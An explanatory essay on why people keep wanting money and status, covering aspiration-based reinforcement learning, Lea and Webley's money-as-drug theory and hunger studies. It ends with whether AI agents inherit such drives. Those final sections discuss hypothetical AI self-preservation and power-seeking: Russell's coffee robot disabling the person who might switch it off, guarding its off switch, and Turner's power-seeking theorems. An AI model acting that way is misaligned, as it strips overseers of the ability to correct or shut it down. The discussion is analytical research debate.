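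The best scale in Rayo and Becker's model is more extreme than this one. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, happiness becomes a single step: 1 if a person does at least as well as they could expect after making the best choice, and 0 if they do worse. The expectation should use all the available information. When conditions last from one day to the next, yesterday's harvest helps show what to expect today, so people judge today's harvest against it. When everyone shares the same weather, other people's harvests also help show what to expect, so people compare themselves with their neighbours.

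Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, an earlier draft, combine the two in a formula for the standard:

$$\text{standard today} = \text{own yesterday} + \text{others today} - \text{others yesterday}$$

Suppose the forager picked 10 kg yesterday while the others averaged 12, and today the others average 15. Her standard is 10 + 15 − 12, or 13 kg. If she picks 12 kg, she has improved on yesterday but is still dissatisfied because the others improved by more. If everyone then repeats today's results tomorrow, her standard will be 12 kg and she will meet it, having got used to picking 3 kg less than the others.

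This account predicts that a neighbour who has always been richer will bother people less than one who has recently overtaken them. If people simply had an ordinary drive for rank, both neighbours would bother them equally, given the same gap in wealth.

In this model, no success brings lasting satisfaction. Once a person is choosing as well as possible, only luck makes one day happier than another, and average happiness stays the same whatever the person has achieved before. The model also predicts that people will compare themselves with others, because their neighbours' results show what was possible. This prediction does not depend on assuming that rank helps people find partners.

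The conclusion depends on both faults in the instrument. If there were no limit on how small a difference people can notice, any scale on which more fruit always feels better would lead to the right choice, and the standard wouldn't need to move. However, someone who plans ahead and realises that a good year would raise their standards might hold back to enjoy later years more. Rayo and Becker suggest that people rarely do this because they underestimate how far they will adapt.

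### Dissatisfied agents that learn faster

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, found a different advantage that doesn't depend on a limited scale. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning but changed the reward that the agents learned from. The new reward had three parts:

$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the actual reward from the task, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and $\rho$ is its aspiration level, a fixed standard set by the designer. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose all three weights are 1, a meal gives a reward of 1, the agent had valued the action at 0.8, and its aspiration level is 0.9. Then $f$ is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.3. If the agent finds no food, $f$ is 0 − 0.8 − 0.9, or −1.7.

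Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, and looked for those that led agents to collect the most real reward over their lives. They did not count the agent's own reward $f$ as success but treated it as a rough stand-in for happiness, although nothing in the work suggests that the agents felt anything.

Most of the agents lived on a grid with walls, one square of food and a few traps. The table gives the average real reward that the best agent of each type collected.

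| Task | Outcome only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moved away after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moved away after each meal | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

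Aspiration helped because it made agents explore. An agent rewarded only for outcomes gets 0 from every empty square, so until it finds the food, it values new and visited squares equally and wanders at random. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 from each empty square, so the squares it has visited drop in value while unvisited ones stay at 0. It therefore keeps moving to new squares until it reaches the food.

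Lower satisfaction also helped agents leave when the food had moved. With the discounting that Dubey and colleagues used, an agent that gets 1 at every step learns to value the food square at 100. An agent that aspires to 0.95 gets only 0.05 at every step and learns a value of 5. If both keep waiting after the food has gone and correct a tenth of the error at each step, the first agent's value takes about 690 steps to fall by half, while the second agent's reaches zero in about 50. Adding the expectation term speeds this up further, because the agent is also penalized for getting less than it expected.

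### When dissatisfaction is harmful

These agents can do very badly if they are easily satisfied. One with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 from every empty square, so it can settle far from the food and never look for it. But if the aspiration level is too high, every square seems bad, and the agent may give up on good options along with poor ones.

On a large grid where each meal sent the agent back to the start, some agents began avoiding food. They had passed through the starting area so often, always falling short of their aspiration level, that they learned to stay away from it. In a simplified version of this task, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life raised the average from 132 to 145. Adding the expectation term worked equally well, because a bad square lowers the agent's reward less when the agent expects it to be bad.

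Dubey and colleagues then gave agents ten levers with different average rewards. When the levers differed widely, agents with a fixed aspiration level collected an average of 4,649, compared with 4,384 for agents whose rewards depended only on outcomes. When all ten levers were nearly equally good, both kinds of agent collected about 4,790, but those with an aspiration level were less satisfied.

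In another version, the levers' average payoffs drifted constantly. Agents with a fixed aspiration level did slightly worse than those with none, while agents whose aspiration level rose at every step did best, scoring 34,609 against 32,220 for the outcome-only agent. The rising standard kept them checking other levers, but it also made them less satisfied over time, even as they outperformed the rest. The standard deviation of the scores was about 10,000, though, so the advantage was small compared with the variation due to chance.

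These results have two limitations. First, a designer who sets an aspiration level of 0.9 in a world where food is worth 1 gives the agent useful information about the highest reward available, which the outcome-only agent doesn't get. Second, dissatisfaction was not always the best way to explore. In the lever task where nothing changed, a standard method that favours options the agent is still uncertain about collected 4,876, more than any of the dissatisfied agents.

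A fixed aspiration level also doesn't make an agent want more food, though it changes how the agent learns and leaves it less satisfied. Suppose that over 100 steps one route brings 10 meals and another brings 6. An agent whose only reward is each step's meals minus an aspiration level of 0.9 scores −80 on the first route and −84 on the second. The difference is 4 meals, the same as for an agent with no aspiration level, so once both agents have learned everything about the routes, they should choose the same one. Endless striving requires a standard that keeps rising or a world that keeps offering something new.

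The simulated agents also had no rivals to compare themselves with, although Dubey and colleagues suggest that people might get their aspiration levels from parents, culture or peers. The results support a general restlessness, but they support a drive for rank only if people take their standards from others.

### Goals that stop being interesting once reached

Gershman offers a reason why people would keep choosing new goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone else supplies the goal. His proposed agent picks its own, and prefers goals where it expects to do better than its current estimate. He calls the measure expected prediction error:

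$$U = V - \hat V$$

$V$ is the value the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of that value. Suppose learning a piano piece is worth 10 and the agent currently estimates its value at 4. The goal then scores 10 − 4 = 6. As the agent masters the piece, its estimate rises to 10 and the score falls to 0, so it moves on to another piece. The agent doesn't know $V$ in advance, so it has to predict which goals will turn out better than it estimates.

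An agent that only maximised value would keep repeating whatever it already did well. In Gershman's example, it would reach the end of a maze and stay there, enjoying the victory over and over. An agent following his rule loses interest in goals that are too easy, because they hold no surprises, and in goals that are too hard, because it makes no progress. It also gains nothing by pretending that everything is wonderful, because it would then expect that and the surprise would be zero.

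Some odd human behaviour fits this account. When experimenters asked young children to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach, but children told to play tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. Adults also set themselves arbitrary goals and pursue them with great determination. Gershman mentions a man who holds the record for most pubs visited, at 46,495.

Because people don't lose all interest in good things once they are familiar, Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise:

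$$V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the piano piece is still worth 2 after the agent has mastered it. A person like this would still play old favourites now and then but spend most of their time on new pieces.

Gershman's rule explains restlessness better than a lifelong love of money. Someone whose salary arrives on the same day each month gets no surprise from it, so they should drift towards other goals, such as gardening or chess. They would stay interested in money only if it kept giving them new goals, such as the first million, then the tenth, then a company of their own. Careers do offer such a series, which may be part of their appeal. Gershman says his framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and that researchers still have to test whether it predicts which goals people choose.

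### A reward that engineers might choose too

Dubey and colleagues describe a designer who chooses an agent's reward, a role that natural selection or an engineer could fill. Either may have to produce agents that cope with rare rewards and changing surroundings. If a moving standard helped our ancestors learn, an engineer might give one to an artificial agent for the same reason. The agent's reward could then keep shifting as ours does, even though the agent had no ancestors who competed for food or rank. This is a problem for the transfer claim, according to which AI would share human non-satiation only to the extent that learning causes it. In this case the cause would be the reward itself, which an engineer would have built in as evolution did in people.

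Engineers already use related methods. Gershman describes several programs that earn extra reward for prediction errors, which leads them to explore. Many standard training methods also compare each result with the agent's estimate and strengthen actions that turn out better than expected. But in these methods the comparison is there to make the learning signal less noisy, and the agent's objective is still total reward, so their popularity is not evidence that today's agents want to beat their own expectations.

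An engineer can also remove the restlessness after training. Gershman describes a system by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that learns two sets of values, one from surprise and one from the task's real reward. The system uses the surprise-based values to choose actions during training and the reward-based values during testing.

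## Human evidence that separates the accounts

All of these accounts can explain why a comfortable person keeps wanting money or rank. Their predictions differ more clearly when the person's situation, or the money itself, changes. The table covers four such changes. It includes money's ordinary usefulness as a rival explanation and lists Byrnes's approval reward separately from a drive to be ahead.

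| What changes | Ordinary usefulness | Cached value | Comparative drive | Approval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's present and future needs are met | Stops wanting more | Wants more until experience lowers the value | Wants more while others are ahead or catching up | Wants more if it impresses people |
| Money stops buying anything | Loses interest at once | Loses interest gradually | Loses interest once money no longer shows who is ahead | Loses interest once money no longer impresses people |
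| Everyone's wealth doubles and prices stay the same | More satisfied | More satisfied | No more satisfied | Little more satisfied |
| Nobody else can see the gain | Wants it as much | Wants it as much | Wants it as much | Wants it less, unless imagined admiration is enough |

A woman who secretly inherits a million pounds is richer than her neighbours and knows it, so the secrecy should bother her only if she wants admiration. Secret gains can therefore help to separate two evolved motives, the desire to be ahead of others and the desire to be admired. They can't separate a comparative drive from a cached value, because someone who has learned to want rank for itself would behave, at least for a while, just like someone born wanting it. This makes it harder to find out where the desire came from than what people want.

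### Money as a tool and as a drug

The best-known attempt to explain the desire for money from human behaviour is *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), by Stephen Lea and Paul Webley. They note that most strong human motives, such as hunger and sex, helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, and that other animals have similar ones. But there can't be an instinct for money itself, because money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have adapted to it genetically, and people from societies without money quickly take to it when they move to a society that has it.

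Lea and Webley compare two explanations. Under Tool Theory, people want money only to the extent that they can exchange it for other things. Under Drug Theory, money triggers an older motive without providing the benefit that motive evolved for. Saccharin does this to the taste for sugar. Herring gull chicks will beg from a striped knitting needle because it resembles the sight that normally makes them beg. An erotic story can arouse a reader without looking like anything that aroused our ancestors, and Lea and Webley think money works in a similar way, through what people know about it. They accept that money is a tool, but argue that its usefulness doesn't fully explain why people want it.

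The drug theory of money is very broad. It includes Skinner's account of money as a generalized reinforcer, at least as a strict behaviourist would understand it, and Allport's account of motives that persist after their original causes are gone. Evidence that people want money for more than its usefulness may therefore support the learned account as much as any evolved one.

### Old coins, cash gifts and failed currencies

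Some of Lea and Webley's evidence concerns how people perceive money. In a 1947 experiment by Bruner and Goodman, children overestimated the size of coins compared with similar objects. Lea found that people remembered pre-decimal British coins as larger than the identical coins under their decimal names, after a decade of rapid inflation had cut what the coins could buy. The learned account explains the second result fairly well, since people had learned the old names when the coins bought more. But neither result shows that anyone wanted more coins.

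People also respond to the number on a payslip and partly ignore what it will buy, which economists call money illusion. If a salary rises by 5% while prices rise by 8%, it buys about 3% less, yet the employee may still be pleased. Lea and Webley cite examples from shoppers, investors and small firms. They also report that child support payments in the United States lost value partly because judges, lawyers and parents thought in unadjusted dollars. A cached value would have this effect, because bigger numbers have usually been better, but so would inattention, because adjusting for inflation takes some effort.

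Currencies that lose their value offer something close to a natural devaluation test, and people drop them very quickly. In many Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation, people lost interest in getting the local currency but remained keen to get dollars. Someone relying on a cached value should need several bad experiences with the local notes before giving up on them, so a person who gives up as soon as they hear the notes have lost their value is probably planning. Lea and Webley point out that the loss of interest is rarely total, and that stories of people clinging to worthless notes are common. Some of these people may be sentimental or hope that the notes will regain their value. The stories suggest that a little of money's value outlasts its usefulness, though most of it seems to disappear.

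People can also be attached to a particular form of money. The British press was hostile when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and Americans largely rejected a dollar coin introduced in 1979. Yet people in many countries adopted credit and debit cards fairly quickly. A preference for one form of money over another has little to do with how much money someone wants.

Attitudes to money as a gift are harder to explain by its usefulness alone. Young adults in Britain thought it was inappropriate to give money to their mothers, and people often accept a book token when they would object to the same amount in cash. If only usefulness mattered, money would be an ideal present, because the recipient can buy exactly what they want.

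Lea and Webley also describe a brain-imaging study by McClure and colleagues, in which immediate monetary rewards activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the money was a voucher for an online bookshop and any books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley say this is the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts. But reinforcement learning predicts it without any special drug effect, because a cue that reliably comes before a reward produces a prediction error as soon as it appears. This is why the sound of the tap can excite a thirsty dog before any water comes.

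### Instincts for exchange and play

Lea and Webley say that Drug Theory is feeble unless they can identify the natural incentives that money imitates. They suggest exchange and play, but call this part of their argument speculative.

The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping unrelated individuals who are likely to help in return. Lea and Webley think humans may have evolved to enjoy exchange for itself, because humans live long lives in lasting groups. A person who traded favours with many others had more people to turn to in a crisis. Money might excite this motive even when there is nothing worth trading, as saccharin excites the taste for sugar.

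This would explain the rules about gifts. Close relatives help each other without keeping accounts, so a son who gives his mother cash seems to be treating her as a trading partner. But in Ghana a gift of money can be a sign of respect, and in Cyprus some occasions require one. Lea and Webley expect culture to shape every instinct, so these differences don't refute their account. Still, people evidently have to learn what a gift of money means in their society, and once they have learned it, an instinct adds little to the explanation.

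An instinct for exchange also seems to explain the wrong behaviour. Trading means giving something up as well as getting something, so people who loved exchange should enjoy spending money about as much as earning it. A miser exchanges as little as he can, so he should be very unlikely to have an overactive trading instinct, yet Lea and Webley count hoarding as some support for Drug Theory.

Lea and Webley think play contributes to the desire for money, because children like handling and carrying small objects, and swap toys in the playground long before they earn anything. Play could help explain why people took to coins, which are small, hard and easy to carry. But large fortunes are mostly numbers in accounts, and someone with a million pounds can want another million without ever handling it. Lea and Webley also cite an experiment in which people spent pound coins more quickly than pound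 notes, which fits the play explanation poorly because a coin makes at least as good a toy as a note.

### Conditioning, rare prizes and scarcity

In a reply to Lea and Webley, Romanowich and the Fantinos argue that conditioned reinforcement and extinction are enough to explain the desire for money. Their explanation is simpler than one that adds an instinct for exchange, because both processes occur in laboratory animals that have never traded anything. Conditioning alone doesn't explain why cash makes a poor present, but that has more to do with manners than with why people want more.

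The psychiatrist George Ainslie agrees that money has an emotional value beyond what it buys, but doubts that exchange and play explain it. He questions what either has to do with coins looking larger than they are. His own explanation starts with the pleasant feelings people can give themselves whenever they like by daydreaming, which soon fade with repetition. People would enjoy these feelings more if they saved them for rare occasions, but they find this hard because they overvalue whatever is available now.

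Many psychologists describe this impatience with a hyperbolic formula,

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $A$ is the size of a reward, $D$ is the delay before it arrives and $k$ measures impatience. Take $k$ as 1 per day, and suppose that a person can have a reward of 5 on one day or a reward of 10 three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the larger one is worth 10/14, or 0.71, so the person plans to wait. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one only 2.5, so the person gives in.

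Ainslie thinks people get round this by tying their feelings to events they can't produce at will, such as a win by their team. Money suits this purpose well because it is hard to get and, unlike equally hard but arbitrary goals, useful. He mentions acquaintances who are tempted to drive further for cheaper petrol than the saving justifies, because they enjoy the feeling of winning. They wouldn't be tempted if the trip didn't appear to save them money.

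He says that when income becomes very predictable, it loses its value as an emotional prize, though it buys as much as before. A manager might therefore chase a bonus she doesn't need because, unlike her salary, it is uncertain. For a similar reason, Gershman's agents pursue goals less once they have mastered them. But many other things are rare and hard to get, and a rich person could pursue those instead, for example by entering chess tournaments. His theory therefore explains a lasting desire for prizes better than a lasting desire for money.

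In their commentary *Scarcity begets addiction*, Ascoli and McCabe question whether food differs much from a drug. When people have skipped a meal or two, craving food activates their dopamine system in a pattern similar to that seen in addicts waiting for a drug. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy, is more active in people who have fasted for 36 hours. Rats that eat about 60% of what they would freely choose live about 30% longer. Ascoli and McCabe suggest that people with plenty of food normally eat because they are addicted to it, and that past scarcity may explain why people seem unable to get enough food or money.

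The suggestion is reasonable for food, since an ancestor who ate whenever possible would have been better prepared for a famine. But the rats don't show that eating less would have helped our ancestors, because natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, even if they die sooner. And even people who overeat eventually stop eating. Money also has too short a history for people to have evolved to treat it as scarce, so they would have to learn that it is. That would be a mixed account, in which people evolved a reluctance to stop collecting scarce things but learn which things are scarce.

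### Whether hungry people want money more

Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Hungry for money* that the desire for money grew out of the desire for food, in which case hunger should make people want money more. In one study, hungry participants were less likely than full ones to donate to charity. In another, participants in a room that smelled of food offered less money in a game about giving than those in an unscented room. A third study tested whether the desire for money also affects eating. It affected how many M&M's participants ate, but only among those who weren't restricting their food to manage their weight.

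Hungry people didn't buy or earn anything in any of these studies. A hungry person might give less because they value money more, because hunger makes them irritable, or because they intend to spend the money on food. The Association for Psychological Science's *hunger for money* reports the researchers' speculation that the same clusters of neurons process food and money. Any two rewards could share neurons, so this wouldn't show that one desire grew out of the other.

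A study of cheating also casts some doubt on this idea. According to Aarhus University's *Can hunger make you cheat?*, researchers asked 230 people to go without food for at least four hours, then gave them either ordinary Sprite or a sugar-free version that tastes almost the same. Participants then played a dice game for money. The researchers had predicted that hungry people would cheat more, but the university's *Honestly hungry* reports that they did not. If hunger made money much more attractive, it should have made cheating more tempting. However, most people have other reasons not to cheat, and a sugary drink is a weak substitute for a meal.

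Van Swieten's (2020) Oxford thesis, *Physiological Modulation of Learning and Decision-Making*, measured value more directly. She tested 32 people twice, about a week apart, once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast. They bid up to £2 on each of 20 foods, 20 other items and 20 gambles for money. At the end, a computer picked one item and a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that price bought the item at that price rather than at their bid. Under these rules, it is best to bid exactly what an item is worth to you. Someone who values a mug at £1.50 but bids only £0.75 will miss the chance to buy it for £1, and if they bid £2, they might have to pay £1.75.

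Hungry participants bid significantly more for food (p < 0.0001), but their bids for non-food items (p = 0.642) and gambles (p = 0.100) did not differ significantly. Van Swieten concludes that hunger raised the value of food but not of money.

That conclusion is harder to draw than it seems, because people made their bids in money. Suppose an item is worth $v$ to someone and each pound is worth $m$. The most they should bid is

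$$b = \frac{v}{m}.$$

Suppose that hunger makes each pound feel 20% more valuable. A bid of £1.20 for a mug should fall to £1, because the money is worth more to the bidder while the mug's value is unchanged. But people should still bid about £1 for an even chance of winning £2, because the money they bid and the money they could win both become 20% more valuable. Bids for gambles therefore can't show whether hunger changed the value of money. These bids did rise slightly. If the rise wasn't due to chance, hungry people may have been more willing to take risks. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013) found in *State Dependent Valuation* that people on average took more risks with money as they got hungrier.

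The bids for non-food items are a better test. If hunger had made people value money more, these bids should have fallen, but they hardly changed. This is evidence against Briers and colleagues' claim, though with only 32 people the auction could have failed to detect a small fall. It also could not have detected a change that affected the value of money and mugs equally.

Studies in which people work for rewards avoid this problem. Nettle (2017), in *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*, describes a meta-analysis which found that hungry people would put more work or money into getting food than full people would, but less into getting other rewards. If those other rewards included money, hunger made people less keen to earn it.

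### Impatience and imitation of past success

Hunger affects how people make decisions about money. In *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, Skrynka and Vincent (2019) asked people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. According to the review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, 50 students made these choices once after fasting for 10 hours and once within two hours after eating. The choices were hypothetical, with delays from an hour to a year. Hunger made the students more impatient for all three types of reward, with a standardised effect of 1.73 for food, 0.84 for money and 0.83 for music downloads.

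If money owed part of its value to the food it can buy, hunger should have affected choices about money more than choices about music downloads, which can't buy food. The effects were almost identical, which suggests that hunger makes people generally impatient. A hungry student who takes £10 today over £20 next month may therefore be more impatient without wanting money any more than before.

In another of the Oxford tasks, people earned points that the experimenters converted into pence. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* reports that hunger strengthened people's tendency to repeat actions that had recently been rewarded, without affecting how much they planned. People may therefore rely more on cached values when they are hungry. That could make a hungry person pursue money in familiar ways even if it was worth no more to them. An observer who measured only their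 effort would mistake this for a stronger desire for money.

Van Swieten's result mainly counts against the narrower idea that money gets its appeal from food. Three other accounts predict roughly what she found, so the experiments do little to distinguish between them. A good planner with savings can already afford lunch, and so has little reason to want an extra £2 more when hungry. Skinner's generalized reinforcer is supposed to keep its value whatever a person needs, and a drive for rank doesn't depend on hunger.

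### Feeling poor and eating more

Briers and Laporte looked for an effect in the other direction, from money to food. In *Empty pockets full stomachs*, they report that being short of money, or just thinking about it, can make people want more calories. The effect was limited to food and to people who saw money as a means to other things. They attribute it to money's learned value as a means, not to any value in itself. This explanation is closer to the learned account than Briers's earlier proposal was, which held that the desire for money derives from the desire for food.

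*Dealing with Too Little*, however, describes experiments in which a task made some people feel they had too little and had to make trade-offs. This did not change how much they snacked. So the effect may depend on thinking about money in particular, or it may be unreliable.

Bobby Cheon and Ying-Yi Hong made some people feel lower in socioeconomic status than others, without taking anything from them. Those people preferred, chose and ate more calories. Cheon and Hong suggest that the systems controlling hunger evolved to respond to a shortage of social resources as well as food. If so, comparison with other people can affect even a bodily appetite, which fits the evolved account. But people could also have learned that those at the bottom are more likely to run short, and eaten more as a precaution. The result shows that relative standing matters to people, but it doesn't explain why, and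 it concerns their desire for food rather than for rank.

### Why money and status may have different explanations

Money's usefulness explains most of what people do with it. They drop currencies that stop buying things, they adopt cards that are convenient, and a person with children and an uncertain pension can always use more money. As the philosopher Joseph Agassi says in another of the commentaries, most people want the options that money offers, not the money itself. Usefulness doesn't explain behavior such as clinging to old notes or being pleased with a raise that inflation has already cancelled, but a cached value explains it at least as well as an instinct for exchange or play does. Where the desire for money goes beyond its usefulness, learning is the better explanation.

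It explains status less convincingly, because it doesn't easily account for why a title would lose its appeal if everyone got it. The income-rank studies also suggest that relative income matters to people, though their findings differ on whether absolute income matters too.

Money and rank can also conflict within a marriage. Lea and Webley cite research on British couples in which some wives of unemployed men stopped working to avoid the strain of becoming the main earner. These women gave up real wages, unlike people answering a survey about imaginary incomes. They may have had other reasons, such as avoiding a loss of benefits, but their choice is hard to explain if money matters only for what it buys.

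There is less evidence about gains that nobody else can see. Most of the office workers mentioned earlier preferred a better title, which colleagues would see, to a raise that might stay private. This fits approval reward better than private satisfaction in being ahead, although the workers may have thought the title would help them get their next job. Misers, who are rare, are a counterexample because a hidden hoard impresses nobody.

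Studies of young children can offer evidence about whether a desire for rank is innate, but they wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a four-year-old gives up a sticker to make sure another child gets even fewer. She may have been born disliking second place, or her older brother may have taught her that whoever has more gets to choose the game. The same choice by a two-year-old would be stronger evidence that the desire is innate, because she has had less time to learn it. Twin studies of materialism or ambition wouldn't settle the question either, because a heritable ambition can still be learned, as Ana's might be.

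Lea and Webley think people who seek money for status are mostly using it as a tool, so their behaviour can be explained without treating money as a drug. Their desire for money would then be instrumental, but it would serve a desire for rank that others could always frustrate. A banker with $50 million might have no attachment to money itself and still want more because the banker next door has $60 million. To explain his behaviour, we would need to know why he cares about rank, which most research on money doesn't address.

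### The experiment that would decide most

The devaluation test could separate these motives if researchers adapted it for people and ran it for long enough. Several hundred volunteers would spend some months earning tokens that could buy many things. The work would have to be dull, like listening to the noise in Hsee's chocolate experiments, so that nobody did it for fun. The experimenters would then announce that the tokens would never buy anything again, but that anyone could keep earning them. Some volunteers would see only their own total. Others would also privately see their rank among anonymous players. The rest would appear by name on a public leaderboard.

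Volunteers who had wanted the tokens only for what they could buy should stop working at once. If the tokens had a cached value, some people in every group should keep working for a while and then lose interest. A drive to be ahead should keep people working in both groups with a rank, while approval reward should mainly affect those whose names appeared in public.

The experiment could also help show whether the desire for rank was learned, because being ahead of strangers in this game would lead to nothing else. Under the simple learning rule, a learned value should therefore fade. Even if people corrected only a twentieth of the error each day, less than 5% of the value would be left after 60 days. If volunteers who saw their rank privately were still working much harder after six months than those who saw only their totals, a learned value would be a poor explanation. If the difference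 disappeared, that would count against an innate drive to outrank people in general, although there might still be an innate drive to outrank colleagues, neighbours or friends.

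## The claim that artificial agents inherit only the learned mechanism

If a program took part in that experiment and kept earning worthless tokens, an inherited drive to outrank others probably couldn't explain its behavior, because a program has no ancestors. The transfer claim relies on this difference between people and machines, and it has five premises.

| | Premise | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
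| 1 | People keep wanting money and rank because they have learned to value them and because they have a comparative drive. | People |
| 2 | The comparative drive comes from natural selection. | People |
| 3 | Reinforcement makes an agent value whatever leads to reward, and that value can outlast its use. | Training |
| 4 | Reinforcement does not give an agent a comparative drive. | Training |
| 5 | Learning is similar enough in people and machines to produce the same lasting desires in both. | The likeness between them |

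If all five are true, an agent trained by reinforcement should share human non-satiation only to the extent that learning causes it.

The first premise leaves out ordinary usefulness, which explains most of what people do with money. A machine could want money because it is useful, even if it had no cached value for money and no interest in rivals. If its goal had no limit, it might never have enough. The fifth premise is also uncertain, because a cached value can outlast its use only in an agent that stores values and is slow to correct them. A program that calculated the consequences of each action from scratch might not share even the learned part of the human trait.

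### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that machines would have no drive to dominate. People confuse this drive with intelligence, they wrote, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. They saw intelligence as only a means, like horns, which don't make an animal want to fight. In their view, animals get their goals from natural selection, and AI systems, which never went through it, can be intelligent without wanting to survive or rule.

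Zador and LeCun point to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce the drive for dominance, since males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence. The drive also appears where winning brings mates, as the evolved account predicts.

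But this evidence doesn't show that only selection can produce such behaviour. The AI researcher Alexander Turner pointed out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that never evolved might come to protect itself for another reason.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several researchers argued about it. A *LessWrong*-style forum later copied the exchange for reference under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

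The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy world in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person in this world might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the agent off first. The agent's expected value is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing remains the better choice even if the chance is one in a million. Russell's point was that this agent has a reason to stay switched on because its only goal is to deliver coffee, which it can't do while switched off. Nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

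The result assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it carried a 2% risk that other people would retaliate and stop the agent, pressing would be worth 0.98, and the agent should leave the button alone. Zador raised the risk of retaliation, and added that a robot too powerful for retaliation to stop could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the world he had defined, and that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, but a robot that used a force field would still be protecting itself without an instinct to do so.

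LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about Russell's example, because the robot has no reason to stay switched on after the delivery. But a robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee would always have another delivery to make, and so a reason to stay on. Another participant, Elliot Olds, had mentioned an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and that task has no end either.

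LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an animal that lives alone gains little from ruling others, so an orangutan that sought dominance only when it was useful would rarely seek it. The coffee example doesn't support a general rule either, because the button is worth only 0.01 to the robot when the chance of being switched off is 1%, but 0.9 when the chance is 90%. An instrumental motive can be very strong if the goal matters enough and the means makes enough difference to it. But unlike a hardwired drive, it disappears when the means stops making a difference.

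Much of the debate was about whether designers would give a powerful machine the wrong objective. LeCun thought they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give it an open-ended one without safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 10 for harming anyone would reduce the value of pressing the button from 1 to −9. LeCun also expected engineers to correct a machine's objective whenever it caused trouble, and he cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as proof that they notice and fix such mistakes. Russell took the same decision as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective.

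Facebook's engineers could change their software without its resisting, so the case is weak evidence about an agent with a reason to resist. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and therefore avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining 0.1% risk.

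Russell's argument challenges the conclusion of the transfer claim, because an agent without a drive to dominate might still seek power. The argument is compatible with the claim's fourth premise, since Russell never claimed that machines would inherit that drive.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Russell's example involves a single goal, but a slightly larger example shows why many goals could lead to the same behaviour. An agent stands at a fork. The left path ends in room A, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to rooms B and C. The agent will stay permanently in whichever room it enters. Its goal assigns each room a different score of 1, 2 or 3, so there are six possible goals.

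| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Under four of the six goals, the path with more options is the better choice, even though having options earns no points. If there were ten rooms on the right, the best room would be there under ten of every eleven goals. If room A represents being switched off, staying on is the better choice under most goals.

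Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They define the power of a situation $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward the agent would get if it acted as well as possible under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current situation, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front, which depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

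If each room's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one room available has a power of 1/2, and an agent with two has 2/3. With $n$ rooms its power is $n/(n+1)$, so the eleventh room adds 1/132. Each extra room increases power, but power never exceeds 1. An agent that didn't yet know its preferences, and had 0.01 deducted from its score for each extra room, would stop at nine. Under Cannell's measure of empowerment, by contrast, every doubling of the options adds one point.

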